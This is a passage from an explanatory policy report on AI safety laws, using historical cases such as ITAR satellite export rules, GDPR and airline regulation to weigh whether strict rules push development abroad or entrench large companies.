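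Researchers studying AI rules also lack some of what made the seat belt studies possible. Tens of thousands of road deaths a year provided enough data to detect a change of a few per cent. The catastrophes that California's law defines should be so rare that years without one would prove little for either side. Researchers will have to count warning signs instead, such as thefts of models or failures in testing, and show that these are linked to catastrophes. They will also have few comparison groups. The largest developers sell in every American state, so a company that changes its practices to satisfy Illinois will probably change them for customers in Texas as well. The closest to an unregulated group may be developers just under the state laws' revenue threshold, but they are smaller and tend to have weaker models, which affects the risk with or without a law.

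## Do strict rules drive development to other places?

A safety rule can make the world safer overall even if it drives some activity elsewhere. The net effect depends on how much safer the rule makes the activity that stays, how much leaves, and how dangerous the relocated activity becomes.

### When relocation makes a rule perverse

Suppose that each unit of an activity carries a risk of 1 before a rule takes effect. The rule cuts this by a share e for everyone who stays, leaving 1 − e. A share m of the activity moves to a place where each unit carries r times the old risk. As a fraction of the baseline, the total risk is now

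R₁/R₀ = (1 − m)(1 − e) + mr.

The rule is perverse if this comes to more than 1. Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms in m shows that, when r is above 1, this happens if

m > e/(r − 1 + e).

The right-hand side is the break-even share: the fraction of the activity that can leave before the rule does more harm than good.

If a strong rule cuts risk by 40% and the destination is one and a half times as risky as conditions before the rule, then e = 0.4, r = 1.5, and the break-even share is 0.4/0.9, or 44%. The rule would still reduce total risk as long as less than 44% of the industry left. If a weak rule cuts risk by 10% and the destination is twice as risky, the break-even share is only 0.1/1.1, or 9%.

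If 10% of the activity leaves in each case, total risk falls to 0.69 under the strong rule and rises to 1.01 under the weak one. The offset k equals m divided by the break-even share, so relocation cancels a little over a fifth of the strong rule's benefit and slightly more than all of the weak rule's.

The rule most likely to backfire is one that does little for safety but irritates companies enough to make them leave. Stricter rules probably drive more companies away, but they also tend to do more for safety, so strictness alone doesn't determine whether a rule will backfire.

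It is easy to misread r. It compares the new place with the situation before the rule, and not with the safer situation that the rule creates. A company that moves abroad and carries on exactly as it did before has an r of 1, and the break-even share is then 100%. Relocation of that kind can make a rule futile, if everybody leaves, but never perverse. For perversity, the activity has to become more dangerous than it was before anyone regulated it, perhaps because the new country has weaker laws of other kinds, or because a less careful foreign rival takes over the customers. (The formula counts lost customers as activity that has moved, even if no company has packed a single box.)

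Lead recycling shows that r can exceed 1. The United States tightened its limit on lead in the air in 2009, and most of the affected plants recycled old batteries. In *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen found that airborne lead fell sharply near those plants while exports of used batteries to Mexico rose markedly. Mexican recyclers increased production, and newborns' health worsened within two miles of their plants compared with areas slightly farther away. NBER's *Tighter US Lead Pollution Standards Shifted Industry to Mexico* (2021) identifies the harm as a rise in low birthweight.

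The tighter limit helped Americans living near the old plants, so anyone who counted only American babies would call it a success. Whether it did more harm than good overall depends on how many batteries moved and how many people live near the plants on each side of the border. Lead mostly harms people close to the plant, but an AI-assisted pandemic or cyberattack could start in one country and hurt people in another, so a government that drove a dangerous project abroad might not even protect its own citizens.

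### Satellites lost their customers

American companies built most of the world's commercial satellites in the 1990s. After a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed in 1996, members of Congress feared that American manufacturers' help in finding the cause had let China improve its missiles. From March 1999, a new law placed commercial satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the export rules for weapons. Manufacturers needed the State Department's approval to export a satellite, and even to discuss its technical performance with a foreign customer.

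The industry warned that buyers would go elsewhere. Its market share did fall, but published figures for the fall differ widely.

| Source | US share before | US share after | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | 75%, average over a decade | 45% in 2000 | Apparently orders |
| The Space Review | 83%, average before 1999 | 50% since 1999 | Communications satellites |
| Hoffner | 63% in 1996–98 | 41% in 2002–05 | Revenue, booked at launch |

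The 45% comes from an industry study described in the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*. It seems to be California's share of the geostationary satellite orders that Californian and European manufacturers announced in 2000, which was 13 out of 29. In 1998, California had 16 orders and Europe had 6, which gives California 73%. California's share fell mainly because Europe's annual orders rose by ten, while its own fell by only three.

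The lowest starting figure, 63% for 1996–98, comes from Hoffner's *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (2020), an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It measures revenue, which the industry records in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order. The figure therefore reflects satellites that customers ordered in the early 1990s, and an order lost in 1999 would not appear until about 2002. The highest starting figure comes from *The effects of export control on the space industry*, a 2006 essay in The Space Review, and covers only communications satellites. Despite these differences, all three measures fell by between 22 and 33 percentage points within a few years of the change.

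Customers' explanations are better evidence than market shares that the rules were to blame. The head of Intelsat, a US-based satellite operator, said the company was prepared to pay slightly more for a foreign satellite because getting basic information from American bidders had become so difficult. The Space Review reported that Arabsat left its usual American supplier in 2003 mainly because it feared export rules would delay delivery. It also reported that no Chinese operator had ordered a satellite subject to American export rules since 1999.

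From 2002, the French manufacturer Alcatel Space advertised "ITAR-free" satellites, which supposedly contained no parts covered by the American rules, so that customers could launch them on cheap Chinese rockets without US government approval. Alcatel's market share rose from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004.

The State Department instead attributed the American decline to stronger foreign competition and technical faults in American satellites. Even *Preserving America's Strength in Satellite Technology* (2002), by a CSIS commission that wanted looser rules, listed exchange rates, new suppliers and European industrial policy as other causes. But it concluded that the rules had done significant damage, noting that imports rose from 19% of the spacecraft and parts used in the United States in 1998 to more than 40% in every year that followed.

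Hoffner is more sceptical. The steepest fall in the American market share coincided with the dot-com crash, which bankrupted the American satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar. The share was recovering by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, while ITAR still applied. Even the best-selling ITAR-free satellite contained American components whose makers had neglected to obtain export licences.

These doubts weaken the claim that export rules did lasting damage to the American satellite industry more than the claim that they harmed it at all. The crash may explain much of the fall in revenue, but it doesn't explain why Intelsat and Arabsat gave export rules as their reason for looking abroad. The later recovery doesn't show that the rules did no harm, because, as Hoffner concedes, the American share might have been even higher without them. But the recovery does count against The Space Review's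 prediction that the United States would lose its lead in experience in less than a generation.

Very few companies moved. In a Commerce Department survey published in 2014, which Hoffner reproduces, 1.9% of respondents said export rules had caused them to relocate production or research abroad, while 25.7% said they had avoided exporting products covered by ITAR. The department estimated lost foreign sales between 2009 and 2012 at $988 million to $2 billion.

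The industry's warning was therefore largely right as a jeopardy objection for about a decade. The perversity objection is that the rules also weakened American security by pushing other countries to build their own satellites. China did develop its own satellite platform, and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela. But Hoffner points out that China and Europe already had military and economic reasons to build space industries, so how much the rules sped them up is unknown.

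### BASF followed its market

In the European Union, a company needs official approval before farmers can grow its genetically modified crop. The German chemical company BASF spent 13 years obtaining approval for Amflora, a potato that produces starch for industry. In January 2012 it gave up on the European market and announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant science division from Limburgerhof in Germany to Raleigh, North Carolina, close two smaller sites in Germany and Sweden, and stop developing crops meant only for European fields.

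BASF did move some of its GM crop work to the United States, but the move was modest. DW's *Giving in?* (2012) reported that the division would lose about 140 jobs, many of which would go to the United States or to other BASF offices in Berlin and Belgium. Site Selection's *European Vacation* put the number of positions going to North Carolina at 123 over two years. Research also continued in Europe. Spudman's *BASF moving subsidiary & stopping GM development* (2012) listed Ghent and Berlin alongside Raleigh as the places where BASF would concentrate it. BASF said at first that it would pursue its pending applications for approval, but a year later BASF (2013) announced it was abandoning the European applications for its potatoes.

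It is harder to say how much regulation caused the move. Stefan Marcinowski, a member of BASF's board, blamed a lack of acceptance among consumers, farmers and politicians. The division's president, Peter Eckes, mentioned "regulatory conditions" as well as the social and political climate, according to ISAAA's *BASF European Operations to Move to U.S* (2012). By one estimate, 80% of Germans opposed genetically modified crops in 2009, and BASF had to keep its test fields under constant guard. Even with faster approvals, it might still have found few buyers. But the approval system was a serious obstacle too. Only two modified crops were approved for cultivation in the EU at the time, Amflora and a maize made by Monsanto, according to Chemistry World's *German chemical giant moves its transgenic plant operations from Europe*.

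A laboratory in Raleigh did not exempt BASF from these rules. Europe's approval requirement is a market-access rule, so an American company that wanted to sell seed to German farmers would have faced the same wait. BASF avoided the requirement only by giving up those farmers as customers, which it could do because farmers in the Americas and Asia were buying. A market-access rule can therefore drive research away, but only if the company no longer thinks the market is worth the trouble.

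BASF's relocation didn't stop the rule from controlling what grew in European fields, which was its purpose, but Europe lost jobs and research. Maurice Moloney, then head of the British institute Rothamsted Research, argued that European farmers would also lose crops that needed less pesticide. The relocation is therefore a case of jeopardy, and how serious the loss was depends on how useful those crops would have been.

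### Stem cell researchers found other money

In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which scientists obtain by destroying embryos. Federal grants could pay for work on existing cell lines, but not for creating or studying new ones. The restriction did not apply to private or state money. Scientists and journalists worried that the United States would fall behind in a field that American researchers had helped found three years earlier.

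Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, tested this with the difference-in-differences method. They counted how many later papers cited 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells, separating American authors from foreign ones. They compared these counts with citations to 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. RNA interference was also a major discovery of 1998 with American origins, but the government placed no new limits on research in that field.

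American output on stem cells fell 35 to 40% short of what the comparison predicted. The shortfall was about 59% in 2002 and 2003 and 29% from 2004 to 2007. When Furman and colleagues looked at 2007 alone, they could no longer detect a gap.

They also found that researchers at the 25 leading American universities caught up almost completely after 2003, while those at other American institutions recovered only in part. Harvard, for example, opened a stem cell institute in 2004, attracted about $50 million from donors within two years, and kept the work physically separate from anything that federal grants paid for. American researchers with foreign co-authors fell behind only in 2001.

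Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), however, later concluded in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells worldwide from 1999 to 2010. Researchers based in the United States wrote 34% of them, compared with 31% of papers on other stem cells and 34% of papers on RNA interference.

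The two results conflict less than they seem to. Only 42 of the 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells, about 2%, appeared in the field's first five years, so an early American slump hardly shows in a total for the whole period. Furman and colleagues measured each year separately and counted every paper that built on the founding discoveries, which made the slump visible. Both groups describe an early lag and then a recovery.

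The two studies do disagree about the middle of the decade, when Furman and colleagues still found a gap. Their design is stronger for this question because it compares changes over time. A comparison of shares would miss a loss if the United States would otherwise have had more than its usual share of the new field.

State governments replaced some of the federal money, providing $250 million in 2007, and research became concentrated in the states that paid, especially California and Massachusetts. American researchers also got round the limits by working with foreign partners. Almost 30% of American papers in the field had a co-author abroad, and American researchers favoured partners in countries with permissive rules much more strongly than in other fields.

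Legal restrictions on the research itself seem to have had a much larger effect. Vakili and colleagues identified ten countries, including Germany, Japan and Italy, where law or strong cultural norms constrained it. These countries produced 28% of papers on other stem cells in the same period but only 11% of papers on human embryonic stem cells. An American scientist could get round the funding limit by finding another donor, but a German scientist who wanted to create new cell lines had to leave Germany or give up.

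Even where the American limits worked, people who wanted fewer embryos destroyed had reason to be disappointed. Vakili and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Moon and Cho, who found that the American share of research on creating new cell lines fell after 2001 while permissive countries increased theirs. Officials and scientists in China, India and Brazil told another researcher that American reluctance had given them an opportunity. For the narrow activity the policy targeted, the objection that limits would be futile was at least partly right.

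### Most factories stayed where they were

Economists have studied relocation most closely in polluting industries. The pollution haven hypothesis is that strict environmental rules raise costs and so push these industries towards countries with laxer rules. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, reviewed two decades of research on what happened after such rules took effect. They found that the rules can reduce trade, jobs and plant construction in the short run, especially in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, but that these effects were small compared with the general movement of industry.

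In one of the studies they describe, which covers 42 countries, when the difference in energy prices between two countries widened by 10%, imports from the country with cheaper energy rose by about 0.2%. Differences in energy prices explained only 0.01% of the variation in trade. Wages, skills, transport and the cost of building a plant mattered far more.

Strict rules have more effect on where companies locate when the alternatives are close together. In New York State, counties under stricter federal air-quality rules attracted nearly 63% fewer relocating plants than other counties, whereas a study comparing whole states had found no systematic effect on where companies built. Dechezleprêtre and Sato suggest that neighbouring counties have similar workers, roads and customers, so the rules are one of the few differences between them. A company's threat to leave is therefore more believable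 when it could move to the next county than when it would have to move overseas.

An average for all manufacturing can also hide what happens in the industries that move most easily, which economists call "footloose". Cement production is hard to move because the works is expensive to build and the product is heavy, but a lorry can carry used batteries across the Mexican border. How easily a particular industry can move is a better guide to whether it will leave than the average is.

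Some of the apparent losses are also transfers. According to one study in the review, strictly regulated counties in the United States lost about 590,000 manufacturing jobs because of air-quality rules between 1972 and 1987. But some of those jobs moved to less regulated counties nearby, so the country as a whole lost fewer.

### Cambridge kept its biologists

In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), suspended research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Councillors feared that an engineered microbe might escape from a laboratory in a crowded city. That December the MIT biologist David Baltimore, who had won a Nobel prize the year before, predicted that many leading researchers would leave unless the council lifted the ban. John Dowling, the head of Harvard's biology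 department, told the student newspaper that he knew of nobody who would leave (McGinn, 1976, *Nobel Laureate Predicts Exodus Due to DNA Ban*).

Baltimore's prediction was never fully tested, because the ban soon gave way to regulation. In 1977 the city allowed the research but prohibited the most dangerous class of experiments, made the federal safety guidelines binding and set up a committee to enforce them. The city's health commissioner believed no other place in the world had such prohibitions.

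Some work did move elsewhere at first. Scheffler's history of these rules, *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025), recounts that Harvard biologists borrowed laboratory space at MIT or in New York while they waited for a suitable laboratory of their own. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist, did important gene-cloning experiments at a British biological warfare laboratory because he feared delays at home.

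Companies could leave more easily than universities, and several in California did. Genentech chose industrial South San Francisco partly because it feared demands for regulation in other towns, and Cetus, based in Berkeley, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighbouring Emeryville. In 1982 the *New York Times* attributed the industry's early growth in California to looser rules than those in Massachusetts towns.

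Yet when Biogen, a new company Gilbert had helped found, looked for an American site in 1980, it chose Cambridge, although one of its investors had warned about the city's rules and suggested alternatives nearby. The company's scientists wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT, and its Swiss vice-president noted that Cambridge had already fought over recombinant DNA, while "there is uncertainty in surrounding communities". Biogen even reminded the city that it had accidentally repealed its own ordinance. The company accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but refused to reapply for its permit every year, because a future council could then have shut down a plant that had cost millions.

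Uncertainty mattered a great deal to another company, Genetics Institute. It applied to open a laboratory in neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules on recombinant DNA. Residents objected, the city began to draft an ordinance, and the company withdrew in January 1981. The mayor, quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Firm Withdraws Bid Amid Regulation*, thought the restrictions had put the company off. Scheffler stresses that Somerville might have banned the research altogether. The risk of a ban fits better with the company's later choice, because after a further dispute in Boston it settled in 1982 in Cambridge, which already had restrictions similar to those drafted in Somerville.

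Cambridge and the surrounding area later became the densest centre of biotechnology in the world. Cambridge Day, a local newspaper, reported in June 2026 that 130 biotechnology companies held permits for biological research in the city. Scheffler counts ninety communities in the Boston area with their own rules by 2024. For years the industry's association promoted the Cambridge ordinance as a model, and banks considering a loan for a new laboratory wanted proof that the company had the city's approval.

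There is good evidence that strict rules did not drive the biotechnology industry out of Cambridge, but only suggestive evidence that they helped it grow. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the ordinance "anchored" the industry there, and Biogen's internal papers give this some support. But we can't observe how the industry would have developed in Cambridge with the same universities and no ordinance, and biotechnology also flourished around San Francisco, where companies had avoided strict towns.

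### What decides whether an activity leaves

These cases differ in what the rule applied to, how people could escape it, what it cost them and what kept them from leaving. AI safety laws are so new that the last row of the table is inferred from their wording and from how developers work.

| Case | The rule attached to | Easiest way out | Main burden | What kept people in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
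| Satellites | Goods of American origin | Buying from Europe | Delay and uncertainty over each sale | Little, for foreign customers |
| Modified crops | Crops grown in Europe | Giving up the European market | 13 years' wait for approval | Some research staff |
| Stem cells | Federal grants | Private, state or foreign money | Separate laboratories and funding | Universities and colleagues |
| Air pollution | Factories in a place | The next county | Usually about 1% of turnover or less | Plants, workers and customers |
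| Recombinant DNA | Laboratories in a city | The next town | Inspections, fees and some banned experiments | Harvard and MIT |
| AI developers | Mainly models sold or used in a place | Giving up the market | Documents, reports and, in Illinois, audits | Customers, engineers and computing clusters |

Whether a strict rule drives development elsewhere depends mostly on whether it is a location rule, such as a limit on a factory's chimney emissions, or a market-access rule, such as a standard for every car sold in California. *International Competitiveness and the Auto Industry* (2017), by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, accepts that rules on manufacturing may push factories abroad, but does not extend the argument to standards for the cars themselves.

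On this factor, AI developers look more like carmakers than factories, because New York's and the EU's laws also apply to products sold there, wherever they were developed. The relocation formula can allow for this. Suppose 20% of AI development leaves, but the companies responsible for nine-tenths of that share keep selling in the regulated market and so remain bound by its rules. Then only 2% of development has escaped the rules. Even for the weak rule in the earlier example, with a break-even share of 9%, that would cancel only about a fifth of the benefit.

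Other AI rules would be easier to escape. A law requiring a licence for every large training run inside a state would be a location rule, which a developer could avoid by renting computers in another state. Protection for staff who report dangers probably works similarly, because employment law tends to apply where people work. A company could also escape a market-access rule by withholding its products, as BASF did. The record of the laws so far is the place to check whether AI companies have done this in Europe.

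Foreign substitutes caused much of the damage in the satellite case. ITAR applied to American manufacturers in every foreign market but not to their European rivals, so a buyer could avoid it by choosing a European supplier. American makers of encryption software complained of the same problem with export controls in the 1990s. AI customers can also choose foreign models, and if Sacks is right that China trails by only six to nine months, some of those models are close to the best. But a Chinese developer that meets the thresholds and sells in New York has the same duties there as an American one.

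These laws don't apply to customers in Brazil or Indonesia, and an American developer could lose those customers if the rules made its models noticeably worse, slower to arrive or more expensive. ITAR put American exporters at this kind of disadvantage by requiring approval for individual exports. The American state laws mostly require reports and published plans, which a Brazilian customer would hardly notice.

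Strict rules are hardest to enforce on open-weight models. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, someone in New York can download them from a server anywhere in the world, even if the developer has no office, contract or paying customer in the state. The EU's rules do apply to open-source models that pose systemic risk, but a fine does little to deter a company with no European business. If strict rules shifted users from supervised services to these models, r could well be above 1.

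A company also has little reason to move unless complying would cost more than moving. American manufacturers spent an average of about 0.4% of their revenue complying with environmental rules in 2005, and steel, paper and oil companies spent about 1%, according to Dechezleprêtre and Sato. Few of them left the country. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the state laws treat as large, 0.4% would be $2 million a year. A law that required only paperwork and an audit would have to cost a good deal more than that for moving abroad to look sensible.

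Delay can be a bigger burden than cost. BASF could easily have paid for an approval, but it could not wait 13 years for each potato variety. AI models go out of date within months, so a rule that delayed each release by six months would give developers a much stronger reason to avoid a market than any of the four current laws does.

Some parts of an AI company are easier to move than others. Engineers can change offices fairly easily, but a finished computing cluster is as hard to move as a steelworks. However, a company can train a model in a data centre thousands of miles from its researchers, so it can choose a new site each time it builds a cluster, much as manufacturers in New York State chose between counties. Rules on data centres are therefore more likely to push activity elsewhere than rules on published safety plans.

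Talent and capital kept biotechnology in Cambridge even when other towns had no rules. Biogen and Genetics Institute wanted laboratories near the universities where their founders worked. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are headquartered around San Francisco, near many of the engineers they compete to hire and the investors who finance the industry. A developer that left to escape a reporting duty would risk losing people worth far more to it than the cost of the reports. A company that already has a large laboratory in another country has less reason to stay, since it can expand there without asking anyone to move.

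Investors' need for certainty could draw AI development towards places with strict rules or away from them. Data centres, like biotechnology laboratories, are expensive buildings that take years to pay for themselves, and Biogen preferred strict rules that would stay the same to lenient ones that might change. Until New York's new AI office decides what further rules to write, a company planning a large investment in the state won't know all the rules it will face, which puts it closer to the position of Genetics Institute in Somerville than to that of Biogen in Cambridge.

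## Do safety rules entrench large companies?

A large company can gain from a strict rule if the rule hurts its rivals more. Critics of AI safety laws explain this in two ways. The first is that compliance costs roughly the same at every company, so it burdens small companies most, whatever the legislators intended. The second is regulatory capture, in which incumbents use their influence over legislators or officials to obtain rules that keep rivals out. People often say "regulatory capture" when they mean the cost of compliance, but the two problems have different remedies. Legislators can deal with the cost by exempting small companies, but an exemption doesn't protect against capture if the incumbents' lobbyists draft it.

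### A fixed cost weighs most on small companies

Suppose a safety law costs every developer $2 million a year in audits, lawyers and compliance staff. A company with $10 million in annual revenue would spend 20% of it on complying, which is probably more than its whole profit, while a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.02%.

Real costs are seldom completely fixed, because a larger company has more products to check and more staff to train. If F is the fixed part of the cost, R is revenue, and v is the share of revenue taken by costs that grow in step with it, then

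cost as a share of revenue = F/R + v.

Fixed compliance costs are the only part that takes a smaller share of revenue as a company grows, so only they give large companies an advantage. Figures for the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, suggest that both fixed costs and costs that rise with size matter. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2020), in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, cite industry estimates that complying cost companies in Britain's FTSE 350 $1.1 billion and those in America's Fortune 500 $7.8 billion. That averages about $3 million for each British company and $16 million for each American one. The American companies are larger on average, which may explain part of the difference, but the British ones had also been subject to European privacy law for decades and probably had less to change.

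### The GDPR and the web's suppliers

The GDPR is the best-studied modern case of a technology rule that may have helped incumbents. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began to enforce it on May 25, 2018. It governs what companies may do with personal data, including the cookies and internet addresses that websites use to recognise visitors. Companies must collect only the data they need, keep it secure, report breaches, and let people see, correct or delete their data. The law covers any company that targets people in the EU, so it is a market-access rule. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Before 2018, national maximums typically ranged from €12,000 to €600,000.

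Shared responsibility is the part of the GDPR that matters most for competition. Most websites rely on outside vendors for advertising, visitor statistics, video hosting or social media buttons. A website's owner can be responsible for how a vendor handles visitors' data, even if the owner cannot control what the vendor receives. Owners therefore have a reason to use fewer vendors and to keep the ones that look safest.

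Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), in *Privacy & market concentration*, measured what they did. They took the 2,000 most popular sites in each EU country, in the United States, in Canada and worldwide, which came to more than 27,000 after removing overlaps. Throughout 2018 they visited these sites through a connection that made them look like a French user, and recorded every vendor that each site contacted. In the week after enforcement began, the sites used 15% fewer vendors. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. (This is a relative increase, so a concentration index of 1,000 would have risen to 1,170.)

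Vendors owned by Google and Facebook accounted for the increase in market concentration. Johnson and colleagues found that the increase did not depend on whether a site asked users for consent. Economists had predicted that large companies would gain because users consent more readily to familiar names, but website owners, rather than users, had chosen the vendors.

By the end of 2018, the sites were using as many vendors as before. The study's published version, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, reports that the overall rise in concentration had also disappeared by then, but that concentration remained higher among advertising vendors, which regulators scrutinised most.

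Johnson and colleagues' explanation for this weakens the suggestion that a safety law gives incumbents only a brief advantage. In their model, a website owner compares the revenue that vendors bring in with an expected fine, which is 4% of the site's revenue multiplied by α, the owner's estimate of the chance of being caught and punished. As a simplified example, a site with $10 million in revenue and an α of 5% faces an expected fine of $20,000. If dropping a vendor that brings in $10,000 would remove that risk, the owner should drop it. If α falls to 1%, the expected fine is $4,000 and the vendor is worth keeping.

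EU regulators fined none of these vendors in 2018, and 21 of 30 national authorities later said they lacked resources. Website owners may well have decided that the risk was small and gone back to their old vendors. Variation between countries supports this, since websites' cuts in vendors lasted longer where regulators were rated stricter in a survey. Competition may therefore have recovered partly because enforcement was weak. Firm enforcement of such a law could produce more privacy and a more concentrated market, and both could last longer.

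Peukert and colleagues reached a similar result with different data. They followed more than 110,000 websites from May 2017 to November 2018, long enough to allow for trends that began before the law took effect. Google's market share rose significantly, while every other vendor's share fell or stayed the same. Neither group measured prices, so the studies show that the market became more concentrated, but not that websites paid more or got worse service.

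### Apps and venture capital

In a 2022 paper, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen and three colleagues claimed much larger effects on smartphone apps. They reported that the law had caused about a third of the apps in Google's store to leave and had halved the number of new apps being added.

Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, objected that Google itself had removed many of these apps. In December 2017, Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it was already planning to remove apps that handled sensitive data without a privacy policy. The clear-out was the largest in the app store's ten years. The timing also fits the GDPR poorly. The store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in late March 2018, eight weeks before enforcement began. It lost another half a million by the end of April, was stable for a few weeks, and then lost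 750,000 more between May 19 and October.

Apple's store provides a comparison group, since the GDPR, Europe's privacy law, applied to its apps too. The number of apps there fell by about 8% before the law took effect and by about 10% over the following quarters, with no sudden drop. The comparison is imperfect because Apple had always charged developers a yearly fee and removed old apps as it went along. Kollnig and Binns also accept that the GDPR may have made some apps unviable. But one-third is almost certainly too high an estimate of the law's effect, and nobody can correct it without Google's records of the apps it removed.

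Even if the count of lost apps were correct, it would be weak evidence about competition, because many of the apps were abandoned or were copies of popular ones. The fall in new apps would be more worrying, because newcomers are the main threat to incumbents. Kollnig and Binns suspect that stricter reviews and a new search method in Google's store explain part of that fall too.

The evidence on investment points the same way as the evidence on vendors. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals for technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after May 2018. An early version of their study estimated that the number of European deals fell by about 18% relative to the number of American deals. However, 2018 was an exceptionally strong year for American venture capital, and this method can't distinguish a boom in the United States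 from a slump in Europe.

More recent studies suggest that some of the costs lasted. In 2024 Mert Demirer and colleagues used records from a large cloud-computing provider and found that European companies stored 26% less data than similar American ones two years after the law took effect. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), by Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente, estimates that profits fell by about 8% at companies exposed to the law. By its estimates, small technology companies were hit harder than average and the largest ones were barely affected, as the fixed-cost argument predicts.

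A regulation can favor large companies even when they haven't captured the regulator. American technology companies lobbied hard against the GDPR while the EU was drafting it, and the biggest of them still gained market share from smaller rivals.

### How an airline board kept newcomers out

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, set out the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually obtains its own regulation, which operates mainly for its benefit. Governments can fix prices and keep out new competitors, which companies can't do for themselves. The companies have a lot at stake and are few enough to organise, while each member of the public loses too little to make opposing the regulation worthwhile.

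American airlines are the standard example of regulation entrenching large companies. The columnist Erick Erickson uses them to argue against AI rules in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026). He writes that airlines captured the Civil Aeronautics Board, which "in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier", meaning a major airline that flew the main routes between big cities.

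The claim holds up, with a qualification. Congress gave the Civil Aeronautics Board its powers in 1938, and Stigler made the same claim about its first 33 years. A Senate inquiry in the mid-1970s found that between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic service, and granted none. But the board admitted some smaller airlines in the 1940s to serve minor towns, and it licensed charter operators.

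An airline that wanted to fly passengers between states had to persuade the board that "public convenience and necessity" required the service, and airlines already on the route could argue at the hearing that it did not. The board did not control flights within a single state, so fares on those flights give a rough idea of what this cost passengers. Pacific Southwest in California and Southwest in Texas charged far less than the regulated airlines did over similar distances.

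In October 1978, Congress voted to phase out the Civil Aeronautics Board's control of routes and fares but left safety rules in place. New airlines soon entered the market, though the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a separate agency, still had to certify each one before it could carry passengers. A new airline could get a certificate by showing that its aircraft, crews and maintenance met published standards, and competitors had no right to object that a route already had enough airlines.

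The airline case therefore shows that a safety licence need not close a market. Newcomers were kept out because they had to show that the market needed them, which they could not do by proving their competence.

Stigler's own evidence shows that ordinary technical standards can also serve an industry. A rule that applies equally to everyone can still favour an incumbent that helps to set its limits. Stigler studied the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, supposedly to protect roads. States with more trucks on farms allowed heavier loads, and limits tended to be stricter where railways carried freight over the short distances at which trucks could compete with them.

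### What thresholds leave of the cost argument

The American state laws avoid most of the fixed-cost problem because their heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The table applies the invented cost of $2 million a year to companies of different sizes.

| Yearly revenue | Share spent if the law covers everyone | Share spent under a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
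| $10 million | 20% | None |
| $100 million | 2% | None |
| Just over $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The law still favours the largest companies it covers, because smaller ones bear a cost twenty times higher as a share of revenue (0.4% compared with 0.02%). But a company is unlikely to leave the market over 0.4% of its revenue.

A computing threshold also works as a rough test of wealth. If a developer rents chips at $2 an hour each, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the American threshold, costs about $140 million. A developer that can afford this can probably afford another $2 million for compliance. A run of 10²⁵ operations, at which the EU presumes systemic risk, costs about $14 million, so the same $2 million would add about a seventh to the cost. Because the EU has a lower computing threshold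 and no revenue threshold, the fixed-cost objection is much stronger against its rules than against California's.

The argument that safety rules entrench large companies grows stronger with time. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $140 million today will cost $14 million in less than seven years. A rule that applies above a fixed number of computing operations will therefore cover smaller and smaller companies unless officials raise the threshold.

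Exempting companies with low revenue makes the state laws less protective. A start-up can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a very capable model before it has any revenue, and it would then be exempt from most of the laws' duties. Raising the revenue threshold weakens the argument that the laws entrench large companies but strengthens the argument that they miss dangerous developers.

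Some of the cost argument holds even with high thresholds. For example, a company just below a threshold has a reason to stay there. In France, where many labour regulations begin at 50 employees, economists have found unusually many companies with 49 or slightly fewer. For AI developers the effect is probably small. A company with a 20% profit margin would need $10 million more in revenue to cover a new cost of $2 million, or 2% growth for a company at the threshold. A start-up that doubles its revenue every year grows by that much in about ten days.

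Costs passed along the supply chain are a more serious problem, and the GDPR studies show how they arise. Website owners dropped small vendors to avoid being held responsible for them. A bank that buys an AI model may likewise insist on an independent audit because the largest developers can show one. A developer with $50 million in revenue would then have to pay for an audit that no law requires, or lose the customer. Large developers could make similar demands of the small companies that supply them with data or software. An exemption in the law cannot prevent this, because the demand comes from customers.

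Open-weight developers face a different difficulty, because they cannot monitor or withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded, as a company can when it runs the model on its own computers. A rule that required monitoring or withdrawal would effectively ban open-weight releases, however rich the developer was. Erickson's column in The Alpena News names Meta as the competitor most exposed to strict federal rules, because its open models compete with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta is too large for a revenue threshold to exempt it. However, current American laws mostly require documents and reports, which an open-weight developer can supply as easily as anybody else.

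### Amodei's plan and Sacks's charge

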